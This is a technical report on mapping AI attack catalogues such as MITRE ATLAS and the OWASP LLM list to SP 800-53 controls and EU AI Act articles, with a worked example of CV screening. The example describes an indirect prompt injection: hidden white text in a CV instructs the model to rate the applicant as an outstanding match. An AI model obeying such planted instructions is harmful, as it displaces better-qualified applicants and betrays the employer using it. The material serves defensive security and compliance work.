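NIST's method adds three steps to a mapper's existing process. The mapper writes down the use case, chooses a style of relationship, then judges the pairs of entries and records a reason for each.

The use case states, often in a single sentence, who will use the mapping, why they need it, which kinds of entry it compares, in which direction, and how exhaustive it will be. These are the mapper's assumptions, and they affect which links belong in the table. For example, a link from prompt injection to a logging control is useful to someone investigating incidents but may only distract someone designing a product.

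Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to keep the strongest direct relationships and leave out tenuous ones, because a table that includes everything loses its value. An empty cell may therefore also mean that the mapper saw a weak link and left it out on purpose.

A mapping's style determines what its links can express. NIST calls the most basic style a "concept crosswalk", although "crosswalk" commonly refers to any such table. The main labels are as follows.

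| Style | Label | What it means for entries A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Concept crosswalk | None | A and B are related in some way |
| Supportive | Supports (example of) | A is one way to achieve B or part of B, and B is possible without A |
| Supportive | Supports (integral to) | A is a component of B, and B is impossible without A |
| Supportive | Supports (precedes) | A must come before B but is not part of it |
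| Set theory | Subset of | B contains everything in A and more |
| Set theory | Superset of | A contains everything in B and more |
| Set theory | Intersects with | A and B overlap, but each has content that the other lacks |
| Set theory | Equal | A and B are the same, though the wording may differ |

Both of the richer styles also have a label for "no relationship", and the supportive style has one for entries that contradict each other. Another style, structural mapping, records the hierarchy within one document, such as a control and its enhancements.

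Scarfone and colleagues warn that a concept crosswalk shows only that a relationship exists, so the use case is the only context a reader has. They still consider it suitable for mappers with little time, tables that point to further reading, and first drafts that a working group will refine later.

A supportive label means that A helps to achieve B "in whole or in part", so a control that achieves nearly all of B can get the same label as one that contributes very little. The properties in brackets show whether A is necessary, but not how much it contributes.

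Every set-theory label also needs a rationale, because the same two entries can get different labels depending on how they are compared. A syntactic rationale compares their wording, a semantic one compares their meaning, and a functional one compares the results of carrying them out. For example, NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks contain nearly identical outcomes on managing credentials, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The two outcomes intersect syntactically, because each contains a word that the other lacks. They are semantically equal if the two words mean the same thing in their own documents, but if "users" is the narrower term, one outcome is a subset of the other.

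Attack catalogues are harder to fit into this scheme. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot map a technology's components to catalogued threats and countermeasures. Part of the difficulty is that an ATLAS technique consists of what an attacker does and an SP 800-53 control of what a defender does. These sets of actions don't overlap, so set-theory labels such as "subset of" are meaningless between them, though the labels still work between two attack catalogues. A mapper can avoid this problem by restating the attack as a protective goal, such as "text in an email cannot make the assistant send out customer data", and then recording which controls support that goal.

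A mapper should start with a representative sample of pairs and have other experts review it, which reduces individual bias and inconsistency. Scarfone and colleagues also suggest writing each relationship out in full, for example "function X is one way of achieving control Y", which makes a wrong label easier to notice than it would be in a table cell.

### Which links carry through a chain

A company with one table mapping attacks to controls and another mapping controls to laws may want to join them to see which laws each attack concerns. Whether that works depends on how the links are labelled. For example, three documents could have requirements numbered A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {3, 4} and C = {4, 5}. A intersects with B because both contain 3, and B intersects with C because both contain 4. Both links are correct, but A and C have no requirements in common.

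"Subset of" relationships hold across a chain of mappings. If B contains everything in A, and C contains everything in B, then C contains everything in A. When a chain mixes types of relationship, what it can prove depends on the order of the links.

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Subset of | Subset of | A is a subset of C |
| Intersects with | Subset of | A and C overlap |
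| Subset of | Intersects with | Nothing |
| Intersects with | Intersects with | Nothing |
| Subset of | Superset of | Nothing |

In the second row, all of B lies inside C, so whatever A and B share does too. In the third row, the part of B that overlaps C may lie outside A, as with A = {1}, B = {1, 2} and C = {2, 3}.

The last row matters most for hub catalogues, which save work only if mappers can infer links between two outer documents from their links to the hub. Crosswalker's *Registry*, the documentation of a personal mapping project, lists the Secure Controls Framework as a hub that uses set-theory labels and covers more than 175 frameworks. Suppose a hub entry reads "protect AI systems against attack". A duty to check training data and a duty to filter retrieved documents are both subsets of that entry, so software that links them through the hub could present evidence about one as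 evidence about the other. An inferred link is safe if at least one of the two duties equals the hub entry, which requires narrowly defined hub entries.

Supportive links can be chained where they express necessity. If C requires B, and B requires A, then C requires A. "Example of" links do not chain in this way, since A may help with a part of B that is unrelated to C. Even a chain of necessary links holds only if B means the same thing in both tables. Scarfone and colleagues caution against assuming that A supports B in the same way as B supports C, because each mapping has its own assumptions.

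Librarians and web engineers have faced the same problem. SKOS, a World Wide Web Consortium vocabulary for linking thesauri, lets "exact match" links chain but not "close match" links, so that errors don't compound.

NIST provides a way to convert set-theory labels to supportive ones. "Equal" becomes "equivalent" and "subset of" becomes "supports (integral to)". "Intersects with" has no counterpart, so an expert has to judge the pair again or record only that the two are related. Documents written for different purposes will often only overlap, and readers can infer the least from that label. NIST therefore recommends the set-theory style mainly where few pairs would be labelled "intersects with".

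Converting "subset of" can also mislead. A catalogue entry may list several acceptable methods, each a subset of the entry but none of them necessary, and an automatic conversion would mark them all as integral. Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to consider the original context before converting.

### When one entry is much broader than the other

The broader an entry is, the easier it is to link a specific attack to it correctly, but the less that link proves. Testing a system against one ATLAS technique falls within Measure 2.7, the NIST AI framework's subcategory on evaluating security and resilience, so "subset of" is a fair label. A company that has run the test has done part of what Measure 2.7 describes. But a company that reports having met Measure 2.7 may never have run that test, because the subcategory does not list the attacks an evaluation must include.

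Mapping everything at the finest level would take too much work. Scarfone and colleagues describe a document with 10 high-level concepts, 100 mid-level ones and 1,000 at the lowest level, and warn that mapping all 1,000 may produce detail that nobody wants. The task is larger for AI attacks, since pairing about 170 ATLAS techniques and sub-techniques with more than 1,000 SP 800-53 controls and enhancements gives at least 170,000 pairs. At a minute per pair, one expert would need more than 2,800 hours.

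### Coverage scores and direction

Coverage scores hide most of these distinctions because an entry counts as covered if it has at least one link of any kind. The scores also change with the direction of the mapping. TheArtOfService, a company that sells compliance software, publishes two pages that link OWASP's list for LLM applications to its older Top 10 for web applications. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025 vs OWASP Top 10:2025* shows 11 links and 62% coverage. The reverse page, *OWASP Top 10:2025 vs OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, shows the same 11 links and 50% coverage.

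The links touch five entries on each side. The tool divides the LLM list into eight entries, so the score is 5/8, or 62.5%, which the page shows as 62%. The web list has ten entries, so its score is 5/10, or 50%. Both calculations are correct, but a company that wanted to look well prepared could quote the higher score.

The company chose to use eight entries, although OWASP's LLM list has ten. The tool merges several risks, for example treating prompt injection and system prompt leakage as one. TheArtOfService's *Cross-Framework Mapping*, another of the company's pages, lists LLM risks under separate codes. If every link to a merged entry counted for both of its risks, the same 11 links would cover nine of OWASP's ten risks, or 90%, leaving out only data and model poisoning.

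Some of the tool's links also look questionable. It links prompt injection to cryptographic failures and outdated components, but not to the entry it calls "Injection", which it links to supply chain weaknesses instead. The tool probably mixes two editions of OWASP's web list. Its titles match the 2021 edition, but its codes are labelled 2025, and in the 2025 edition A03 stands for software supply chain failures. The 62% score does not depend on whether the links are correct.

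TheArtOfService discloses that the percentages count unreviewed candidate links, while its paid crosswalks count only links that survive a review designed to argue against them. But the first page displays "0 gaps" in its header and reports three compliance gaps in the text below.

A broad entry can make coverage differ greatly between the two directions. If a mapper linked every ATLAS technique to Measure 2.7 and did nothing else, 100% of ATLAS techniques would map to the NIST AI framework, but only one of the framework's 72 subcategories (1.4%) would map to ATLAS.

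Direction affects single links as well as totals. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, calls its own mapping from AI controls to a set of detection rules "one-way and lossy". The rules detect things close to a control's purpose but are not equivalent to the control. Anyone who worked back from the rules to the controls would therefore claim too much.

### One attack, from a CV to the AI Act

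This example applies these labels to a single attack. An employer buys a screening tool that uses a language model to score each CV against a job description. A recruiter reads the 20 highest-scoring CVs. One applicant adds a line of white text on a white background, instructing the model to rate the candidate as an outstanding match. The recruiter cannot see the line, but the model reads it, and the CV moves to the top of the list. A better-qualified person drops from 20th place to 21st, so the recruiter does not read their CV.

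The AI Act classifies recruitment as a high-risk use, and the software firm that sells the tool is its provider. The use case could read: "The provider's security and compliance staff need to know which entries help stop instructions in a CV from determining its score, and what evidence each link needs." The protective goal is for the tool to treat a CV as information about the applicant, never as instructions.

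#### The attack catalogues

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) divides prompt injection, AML.T0051, into three sub-techniques. "Direct" covers attackers who are users of the model. "Indirect", AML.T0051.001, covers instructions in material the model reads, which fits the CV. "Triggered" covers injections that an action or event in the victim's environment sets off, and MITRE assigns it only to agents. It would become a candidate if the tool were an agent that started work whenever a CV arrived.

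The choice of sub-technique also affects the evidence grade for the row. MITRE grades the parent as "Realized" and the indirect version as "Demonstrated", one level lower, so a mapper who cited only the parent would overstate the evidence for the indirect attack. White text has its own technique, AML.T0068, which covers hiding prompts and specifically mentions text in the same colour as the background, so the line in the CV needs two ATLAS codes.

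The matching OWASP entry, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, gives almost the same case as an example, in which an applicant splits malicious prompts across a CV and the model recommends them despite what the CV actually contains. The ATLAS sub-technique maps to LLM01 as a subset, on a semantic rationale, because LLM01 also covers direct injection, jailbreaking and accidents. In one accidental case, a company plants an instruction in a job description to catch AI-written applications, and an applicant who uses a model to improve a CV unknowingly triggers it. The link to LLM01 needs little evidence beyond the doctored CV and its scores with and without the hidden line.

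In NIST AI 100-2, the attack is an indirect prompt injection, defined by the attacker's control over a resource that the model consumes. "Equal" is a reasonable label for the relationship between the ATLAS sub-technique and the NIST class, again on a semantic rationale. "Indirect" is the better reading because the recruiter operates the tool and the applicant only supplies material for it, though someone could object that submitting the CV makes the applicant a user and the injection direct. A mapper should cite the 2025 edition by name because its successor is already in draft.

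These two labels can be chained. If the NIST class equals the ATLAS sub-technique, which is a subset of LLM01, then the NIST class is also a subset of LLM01.

#### The controls

*SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report by Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), links AI threats to SP 800-53 controls. It lists six controls against indirect prompt injection: AC-6, AU-6, CM-5, SI-3, SI-4 and SI-10. It describes the risk that remains but gives no relationship types.

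The ATLAS code appears in two more rows of their table. One covers direct prompt injection, and the other covers "content manipulation", in which someone alters a document to deceive the AI that processes it. That is also a fair description of the doctored CV. The three rows list ten different controls, and only SI-10 appears in all three.

SI-10 covers input validation. The provider could compare the text software extracts from a CV with the text visible on the page and flag any difference. This supports the goal as an "example of", since the provider might achieve it in another way. The evidence would be the share of doctored CVs the check catches and the share of honest CVs it wrongly flags.

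The strength of the SI-10 link is arguable. Input validation works best when a valid input has a definite form, like a date or a postcode, but a CV can contain almost any sentence. A check for hidden text would also miss an instruction written in ordinary black type, which the model would still read. OWASP doubts that any method of prevention is foolproof.

AC-6, least privilege, would have stopped the customer-service assistant's leak but does little here, because the attacker wants a high score and the screening tool must be able to give scores. Tight permissions could still stop a hidden line from making the tool open other applicants' files. The right label is "no relationship" if the goal concerns only the score, and "supports (example of)" if it also covers other applicants' data. The evidence for the wider goal would be the tool's permission settings and a failed attempt to get round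 them.

SI-4, system monitoring, also supports the goal through an "example of" relationship. The provider could raise an alert when a CV contains text addressed to a model, or when a score is far out of line with the applicant's listed experience. To produce the evidence, the provider could plant test CVs and record which ones set off an alert. Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on the alert before the recruiter finishes the shortlist.

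The remaining three controls are weaker candidates. AU-6, the review of audit records, may help to reconstruct an attack but comes too late for the person in 21st place. CM-5 restricts who may change a system, but the applicant changes nothing in the system itself. For SI-3, protection against malicious code, the label can depend on the rationale. Semantically there is little connection, because a sentence in a CV is not code, but a mapper could defend a functional link because the model carries out the sentence much as a computer runs a program. An ordinary virus scanner installed to satisfy SI-3 would still not find the sentence.

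OWASP also recommends human approval for high-risk actions. In recruitment, a recruiter approving a shortlist may notice that a top-ranked applicant lacks the right experience, but won't learn from the shortlist which other applicants should have been on it.

D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, does not yet help with this attack. Its page for AML.T0051.001, *Indirect*, lists no related artefacts because nobody has added any, and it invites contributions.

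#### The NIST AI framework

A test that feeds doctored CVs to the tool supports Measure 2.7 as an "example of", because the subcategory names no attacks and a provider could evaluate security in other ways. "Integral to" is also defensible, because it is hard to imagine a serious evaluation of a tool that reads strangers' documents without a test for instructions in those documents. The mapper should record whether the choice was based on the subcategory's wording, which favors "example of", or on good practice, which favors "integral to".

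The evidence would be a dated report that gives the model version, the number of doctored CVs, and the share that changed the score. A provider that replaces the model should repeat the test, since the old result applies to a system it no longer sells.

#### Articles 9 and 15

If the attack can harm health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must assess it as part of its duty under Article 9 to manage foreseeable risks. The provider could hardly call the attack unforeseeable, since OWASP has published almost the same scenario.

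It is less clear whether the harm qualifies. The displaced applicant loses a chance at a job, and according to the Act's recitals, recruitment tools can appreciably affect people's careers and livelihoods. But the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the right to engage in work and forbids discrimination, does not guarantee anyone a fair place in a ranking. A cautious provider would include the attack. The evidence would be an entry in the risk file stating who could be harmed, how likely the harm is, what measures were taken and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

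Article 15(5) is harder to label because an attack can fall under it in two ways. Its list of attacks includes "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Read literally, that phrase covers the doctored CV, but the Act follows it with the terms "adversarial examples" and "model evasion", which specialists mostly use for attacks on classifiers. ATLAS labels its sub-techniques for crafting adversarial data as applying to predictive AI, and prompt injection as applying to generative and agentic AI. NIST's taxonomy also classifies evasion as an attack on predictive systems. A reader relying on the catalogues could conclude that prompt injection is outside the list.

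The other way is through the paragraph's general requirement on unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. This is the firmer basis, since the attack changes a score by exploiting the model's inability to separate instructions from data. It is still open to question whether the applicant is "unauthorised", because the employer invited the CV upload. But the employer did not invite the applicant to give the tool orders, and most readers would probably accept that as enough to meet the definition.

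On that reading, Article 15(5) requires the provider to achieve the goal as far as is appropriate to the system. As evidence, the provider would describe its defences, report its test results, and explain why it accepts the remaining failure rate.

Under the rules on chaining, the provider can infer only that the SI-10 check contributes something to meeting Article 15(5), because the check helps with part of the goal and the whole goal is part of that article. This follows the same pattern as an overlap followed by a subset. The provider cannot tell from the labels how much the check contributes, or use them to claim that SI-10 satisfies Article 15. The test report that supports Measure 2.7 may well be useful under Article 15 too, but the provider has to show this directly rather than infer it from a link between the NIST framework and the Act.

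#### The bare row and the finished row

A bare version of this row would contain only the codes in the first column below. The mapper has to add the rest.

| Bare row | Relationship | Evidence that would satisfy the link | Is the type arguable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0051 | Parent of AML.T0051.001, the sub-technique that fits | The doctored CV and its scores with and without the hidden line | No, unless the tool is an agent |
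| LLM01 | AML.T0051.001 is a subset of it (semantic) | The same CV and scores | No |
| NIST AI 100-2, indirect prompt injection | Equal to AML.T0051.001 (semantic) | The same CV and scores, with the edition named | Slightly: the applicant might count as a user |
| SI-10 | Supports the goal (example of) | Share of doctored CVs caught and of honest CVs wrongly flagged | Yes: a CV has no definite valid form |
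| AC-6 | No relationship to the score; supports the protection of other files (example of) | Permission settings and a failed attempt to get round them | Yes: it depends on how wide the goal is |
| SI-4 | Supports the goal (example of) | Alerts on planted CVs and a record of the response | Slightly: an alert may come too late |
| Measure 2.7 | Testing the goal supports it (example of) | Dated test report naming the model version | Yes: possibly integral |
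| Article 9 | Assessing the attack is integral to it | Entry in the risk file, with the remaining risk justified | Yes: the harm must concern health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Article 15(5) | Achieving the goal is integral to it, where appropriate | Defences, test results and reasons for accepting the remaining failures | Yes: prompt injection is not named |

The first column would be the same for the customer-service assistant that forwarded order histories, because that attack was also an indirect prompt injection. The other columns would change a good deal. AC-6 would become one of the strongest links, and Articles 9 and 15 would drop out because customer service is not a high-risk use. A compliance officer with only the bare row could not notice either difference.

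## How the published crosswalks are built and kept up to date

The finished row for the doctored CV gave each link a relationship type, the evidence that would satisfy it and a note on what was open to argument. Published crosswalks seldom include that much detail. Most give codes on both sides and a short explanation, which often covers several links.

The largest published crosswalk is OWASP's open-source *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released on 1 September. It links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act, ATLAS and several NIST and ISO documents. SAFE-AI, the MITRE report by Kressel and colleagues that supplied the SP 800-53 controls for the CV example, is narrower and goes from threats to controls. Tables from RAND, a US research institute, instead start with recommended controls and list the threats each one mitigates.

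Other works also cover the law. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's objective and gives examples of relevant laws and standards. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), starts from Article 15 of the AI Act and works down to security measures.

NIST is developing two mappings of its own. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (NIST, 2025) describes a project to adapt SP 800-53 controls to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) arranges advice on AI under the outcomes of the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general guide to managing security risk.

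| Crosswalk | What it links, and at what level | Relationship type or reason | Who made it | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP crosswalk | Single vulnerabilities to controls or articles in 25 frameworks | One implied relationship ("addresses"), with notes | Open-source contributors under a named lead | Text files, data files, web app |
| SAFE-AI, by Kressel and colleagues | Threats to SP 800-53 controls, separately for four parts of a system | No type; one explanation per threat, plus the remaining risk | Nine MITRE authors | PDF, April 2025 |
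| RAND tables | Single controls to single risks | No type; one reason per control | RAND | Tables in a report |
| Cisco framework, by Chang and colleagues | Attacker objectives to articles of law | Explained in prose, as examples | Five Cisco authors | PDF, December 2025 |
| AESIA guide | Paragraphs of Article 15 to chapters; vulnerabilities to measures | Neither | Spanish authorities, advisers and companies in a pilot scheme | Guide, revised December 2025 |
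| NIST overlays | SP 800-53 controls to five uses of AI | Not yet published | NIST, with public feedback | Concept paper and outline |
| Cyber AI Profile, by Megas and colleagues | Advice on AI to Cybersecurity Framework outcomes | More mappings planned | Two NIST and seven MITRE authors | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |

### What a row contains

The following rows, slightly shortened, show how much the entries differ.

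| Crosswalk | Attack or weakness | Control or measure | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | "Denial of Service attack", with ATLAS code AML.T0034 | Environment: SC-05-00, SC-37-00. AI platform: SR-03-00, SR-11-00. AI models: SR-03-00 | Attackers can overload costly computing resources. Query limits and monitoring help. SC-05 reduces the risk but leaves some extra cost or loss of quality |
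| RAND, row II.ACA-2 | API2:2023, API5:2023, API8:2023, "LLM06: Sensitive Information Disclosure", "ML03: Model Inversion Attack" | "Implement access controls and encryption to secure API keys, credentials, and certificates" | Keeps sensitive data such as credentials from unauthorised access and misuse |
| AESIA | "Uncontrolled data sources" | Version control, classification, encryption and tools against data loss, partly under the reference "ISO27001/2 - NIST 800-53" | None |

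SAFE-AI divides a system into four elements: the environment it runs in, the AI platform, the models and the data. Each threat has a cell for each element, so readers can see where a control belongs. The column on remaining risk is rarer and more useful, because it discourages readers from assuming a threat is solved when its row is full. An appendix gives assessors interview questions, arranged by control and element. SAFE-AI identifies 100 SP 800-53 controls that AI may affect.

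The choice of controls is harder to follow. SC-5, NIST's control on denial of service, plainly fits, but SC-37 concerns out-of-band channels, such as sending a password by a separate route, and SR-11 concerns counterfeit components. There may be a reason for including these two (a tampered component could make a system easier to overload), but the row doesn't include one. The ATLAS code is also a loose fit. AML.T0034 is Cost Harvesting, which means running up the victim's bills. ATLAS has a closer match, Denial of ML Service (AML.T0029), and SAFE-AI's own copy of the matrix includes it.

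The row on model poisoning has a more serious fault. The measures recommended in its explanation are controlling access to models and data, testing continually, and setting performance baselines, but the only control listed is SR-3, which concerns supply chain processes. The column on remaining risk includes a warning that access controls cannot eliminate the threat from insiders, although the row lists no access control. A compliance team that copied only the codes into its register would lose most of the recommended measures.

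RAND gives a reason in every row, but uses one reason for several links. The reason in row II.ACA-2 explains why encrypted credentials help against broken authentication, but not why they help against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. An attacker with a valid account can try that without stealing any keys. The link is defensible as partial protection, since fewer stolen keys mean fewer people who can query the model, but RAND leaves the reader to work that out.

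RAND has one table for AI built into internal products and another for external products. The credentials control appears in both with the same wording and the same reason, but the linked threats differ. Model inversion is listed only in the internal table, and AI supply chain attacks only in the external one. The different settings could justify different links, but the reason given is the same in both tables, so it doesn't explain the difference.

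Another row in RAND's table recommends regular monitoring and auditing of how people interact with the model. It links this very general control to 19 threats, including all ten in OWASP's list of risks for application programming interfaces (APIs, which let programs exchange data). By the usual method of scoring, this one control gives RAND's table 100% coverage of the API list. The column is headed "Threats Mitigated", but the reason given is only that monitoring helps with detection and response.

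AESIA has the opposite strength, as its table on data poisoning names methods that an engineer can apply. One is STRIP, which alters data in a controlled way and measures how much the results vary. The table also warns against deleting outliers too quickly, because some are valid data, and against using a common statistical test for outliers when the data are not normally distributed. But an auditor cannot trace these measures to numbered controls. One row recommends managing all connections with external systems that supply data, with the same general reference to ISO 27001 and SP 800-53. The NIST control is probably CA-3, on exchanging information between systems, but readers have to find it themselves.

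According to Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, when the OWASP project covered 41 vulnerabilities from three lists, it had a separate file for each pairing of a list with a framework, 67 in all. Every file was built to show which of the framework's controls address each vulnerability. This works well for a catalogue of controls, but less well for ATLAS, whose entries are attacks, or the AI Act, whose entries are duties. Readers who download the links as data therefore need a label showing what kind of link each one is.

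### Links to the law

AESIA's guide includes a short table that maps Article 15 to the guide's chapters. Paragraph 1 maps to one chapter and paragraph 5 to four, which cover resistance to alteration, manipulated datasets, adversarial attacks and system flaws. Model poisoning and confidentiality attacks have no separate rows, although the article names them separately. The guide covers extraction and inversion together with evasion, whereas the draft standard prEN 18282 treats them separately.

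The guide is more valuable as an interpretation of the law. Article 15(5) protects systems against "unauthorised third parties", and both the misuse of a valid account and the doctored CV raised doubts about who counts as one. AESIA interprets the term broadly, stating that legitimate users may carry out third-party attacks, for example by getting a system to reveal earlier users' queries, and that insiders with inappropriate roles also count. On that reading, a mapper can link misuse to Article 15(5) with more confidence. The guide is not legally binding, and a court could disagree, but a supervisory agency's published opinion carries more weight than a consultant's.

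AESIA also includes worked examples, which few crosswalks do. In one, a provider builds a system that records attendance at work from biometric data. The provider's risk analysis finds that a malicious user could swap the labels on the data to pass as another employee. The provider identifies this as data poisoning, applies STRIP during training, and adds protection against altered labels. The example starts with a risk to a person's rights, identifies the vulnerability behind it, and then gives measures to address it. A test result would make it stronger.

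Chang and colleagues give examples instead of a table. They suggest that their framework can help companies identify and document risks under Article 9 and work out security requirements under Article 15. The wording is cautious throughout, and a disclaimer makes users responsible for checking their own compliance.

Chang and colleagues' most detailed legal example concerns the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that requires states to criminalise unauthorised access to computers and interference with data or systems. They treat goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects an AI system to a new purpose, as an AI version of these offences. The comparison is reasonable, but these provisions are aimed at the attacker. The company whose assistant forwarded order histories would be the victim and would have no duty under them. A compliance officer who copied this mapping into a register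 of obligations would be listing the attacker's offence as a duty of the company.

### NIST's unfinished mappings

NIST plans five overlays for AI, which would give people who build crosswalks a common starting point. An overlay is a selection of SP 800-53 controls that experts have adapted to a particular technology or setting. The five cover generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. They are meant to protect whole systems as well as specific components, such as training data and model weights.

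NIST's work on control overlays for AI is running late. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) gave an annotated outline of two planned reports, one on the general method and one on predictive AI. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project to match the government's new term, "super intelligence". The project's page still offers only the concept paper and the outline.

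Anyone who links AI attacks to SP 800-53 today therefore has to rely on unofficial work. Kressel and colleagues wrote SAFE-AI in April 2025 partly because NIST had not revised its catalogue for AI, and it still has not. NIST (2025) has also raised the idea of mapping SP 800-53 to its practices for secure AI development and its draft guidance on misuse of powerful models, "resources pending".

The Cyber AI Profile is further along. Its preliminary draft appeared on 16 December 2025, with comments due by the end of January. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026 that would map more resources to the Cybersecurity Framework, but the December text still seems to be the latest. Companies can already use the draft's advice, but it is too early to build permanent links to its entries because NIST may reword or renumber them.

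### When a code changes its meaning

RAND's row on credentials refers to "LLM06: Sensitive Information Disclosure", which was correct for OWASP's 2023/24 list. In the 2025 list, LLM06 is excessive agency. OWASP numbers its risks by rank, so the codes change when the order changes.

| Code | 2023/24 list, as RAND uses it | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure output handling | Sensitive information disclosure |
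| LLM03 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain |
| LLM04 | Model denial of service | Data and model poisoning |
| LLM05 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Improper output handling |
| LLM06 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency |
| LLM07 | Insecure plugin design | System prompt leakage |
| LLM08 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Model theft | Unbounded consumption |

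Only one of the nine codes in RAND's table for internal products, LLM01, kept its meaning. The August 2026 list then moved excessive agency up to third place, which had been held by training data poisoning and then by the supply chain in the two previous editions.

The customer-service assistant's leak happened partly because of excessive agency, since the assistant could send mail to outside addresses. If the company's compliance software matched RAND's table to the 2025 list by code, eight of the table's 23 rows would appear as controls against excessive agency, including encryption of API keys and redaction of sensitive text. Of these, only the monitoring row lists that risk, under its old code, LLM08. The row that would have helped most recommends restricting a model's access to internal services and APIs, but the software would file it under vector and embedding weaknesses.

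No error message would appear, because every code exists in both lists, and the coverage score would not change. A person reading RAND's table would probably notice the mismatch, since RAND prints each risk's title next to its code, but software that matches only codes would miss it.

In the same row, RAND writes its API risks with a year, as in "API2:2023", but leaves the year off its LLM risks, which OWASP itself writes in the form "LLM01:2025". Adding the year would be a simple remedy, because software could then refuse to match entries from different editions, or convert them using a table of changes first.

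MITRE avoids this problem because the codes in ATLAS do not express a rank. It can change a name without breaking anyone's links. SAFE-AI calls one tactic "ML Attack Staging", which ATLAS now calls "AI Attack Staging", while prompt injection is still AML.T0051, as it was in SAFE-AI's copy of the matrix. But ATLAS has grown so quickly that a mapping from April 2025 lacks links for at least a third of the present catalogue.

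The meaning of a code can also change within a single document. Chang and colleagues link Article 15 to "System Manipulation (OB-005)" in their main text, but their appendix lists OB-005 as Persistence, which covers attacks that plant lasting changes in an agent's memory or settings. OB-002 is data theft in the main text and jailbreaking in the appendix. AITech-1.3 is multi-agent prompt injection in one and goal manipulation in the other. The main text probably follows an earlier version of the taxonomy. Someone who looked up OB-005 in the appendix would link Article 15 to persistence, which is defensible but not what Chang and colleagues intended.

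### Changes in titles, dates and laws

NIST's taxonomy of attacks began in 2019 as a draft called NISTIR 8269, before it became AI 100-2. AESIA's guide, revised in December 2025, still refers readers to that draft for the state of the art in attacks. By then, the 2025 edition of AI 100-2 had been final for almost nine months, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025). The draft dates from before language models were in wide use.

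NIST has a similar problem. Its planned overlays will draw on the 2025 edition of AI 100-2, but NIST is already taking comments on the successor. Unless the project switches to the newer edition, its first overlay could cite a superseded taxonomy when it is published.

Links to laws go out of date in a different way, because a law's dates can change while its article numbers stay the same. Guilherme Junior's guide to the OWASP crosswalk directs readers who must comply with the AI Act "before August 2026" to a file with a checklist for that date. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the main security duties. The links in the file may still be correct, but the deadline would mislead anyone using that version to plan a budget.

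Article numbers can change too, especially between a proposal and the final law. The same guide mentions an alignment of agent risks with Articles 14, 15 and 52. Article 52 of the Commission's 2021 proposal contained transparency duties for certain AI systems. The adopted Act puts those duties in Article 50, and its Article 52 sets out a procedure for classifying general-purpose models, so the entry may well have kept the proposal's number. A mapper can prevent such slips by citing the published regulation and the date of its latest amendment, rather than "the AI Act".

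AESIA says in its guide that it will update the guide once the Omnibus becomes law. That happened in July 2026, so users of the December 2025 version should look for a newer one.

### Keeping a crosswalk current

The OWASP project automates part of its upkeep. Every week, a program checks OWASP's lists, new research, a US database of software vulnerabilities and the pages of the mapped frameworks, and opens a task for the maintainers when it finds a change. Another program checks each proposed edit for missing sections, broken web links and wrong totals. A template for contributors and a public log of changes help keep the files consistent.

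These checks can show that a source has changed, but a person still has to decide whether each link remains correct. If every list in the September version connects to every framework, the crosswalk covers 1,275 vulnerability-framework pairs, many of which involve several controls. At ten minutes a pair, a full review would take more than 200 hours.

The earlier version gave a total of 20 frameworks in its summary and 23 for the LLM list. The higher total includes OWASP's AI Testing Guide, the CWE list of software weaknesses, and STRIDE, a method for identifying threats, none of which is in the main comparison. Crosswalks can count frameworks differently, so a buyer may not be able to compare them by their totals.

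The format also affects upkeep. The OWASP project writes its mappings as ordinary text files, and a program converts them into structured data. Users can then export the mappings in OSCAL, NIST's format for exchanging information about controls, and load them into compliance software. If the maintainers correct a link, users can fetch the new data and see what changed. A wrong link reaches every company that imports the data in the same way, often without the notes that might have made someone suspicious.

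A PDF such as SAFE-AI is easier to cite because its text stays the same, but its tables are harder to reuse. SAFE-AI writes SP 800-53's AC-2(13) as AC-02-13 so that the codes sort correctly in a spreadsheet. Software that expects NIST's own form will not recognise them until someone converts them. The conversion also needs to keep the four columns for system elements, or a control that SAFE-AI assigns only to the model could end up applying to the whole system.

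More than 170 authors can edit the OWASP AI Exchange guide continuously, and the OpenCRE hub links each section to the matching parts of other standards. The guide has no yearly editions, so contributors can update it quickly when a new attack appears, but a section cited today may read differently next month. A mapper can save one of the project's PDF snapshots and record its date.

Structured data also makes it easy to produce scores. In the OWASP project's web app, users select the frameworks they follow and see their coverage and gaps in about a minute, according to Guilherme Junior. The app labels scores based only on these selections "Self-Assessed". Users can reach higher levels by uploading results from testing tools, and the top level requires evidence for at least 20 entries, about half of the 41 in that version. The labels are a sensible safeguard, but users can also share their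 score cards on LinkedIn, where a score based on selections may look much like one based on tests.

### Recording where a link came from

*EU AI Act* (Saxton, 2026) is a small public crosswalk that records its own origins. It links 31 items from the Act to the controls of the AI Adoption Controls Framework, which Saxton wrote for organisations that use AI. According to a note above the table, Saxton drafted the crosswalk with AI assistance on 9 November 2026 and reviewed and checked it the next day. The note also lists overall confidence as high for 26 items, medium for five and low for none.

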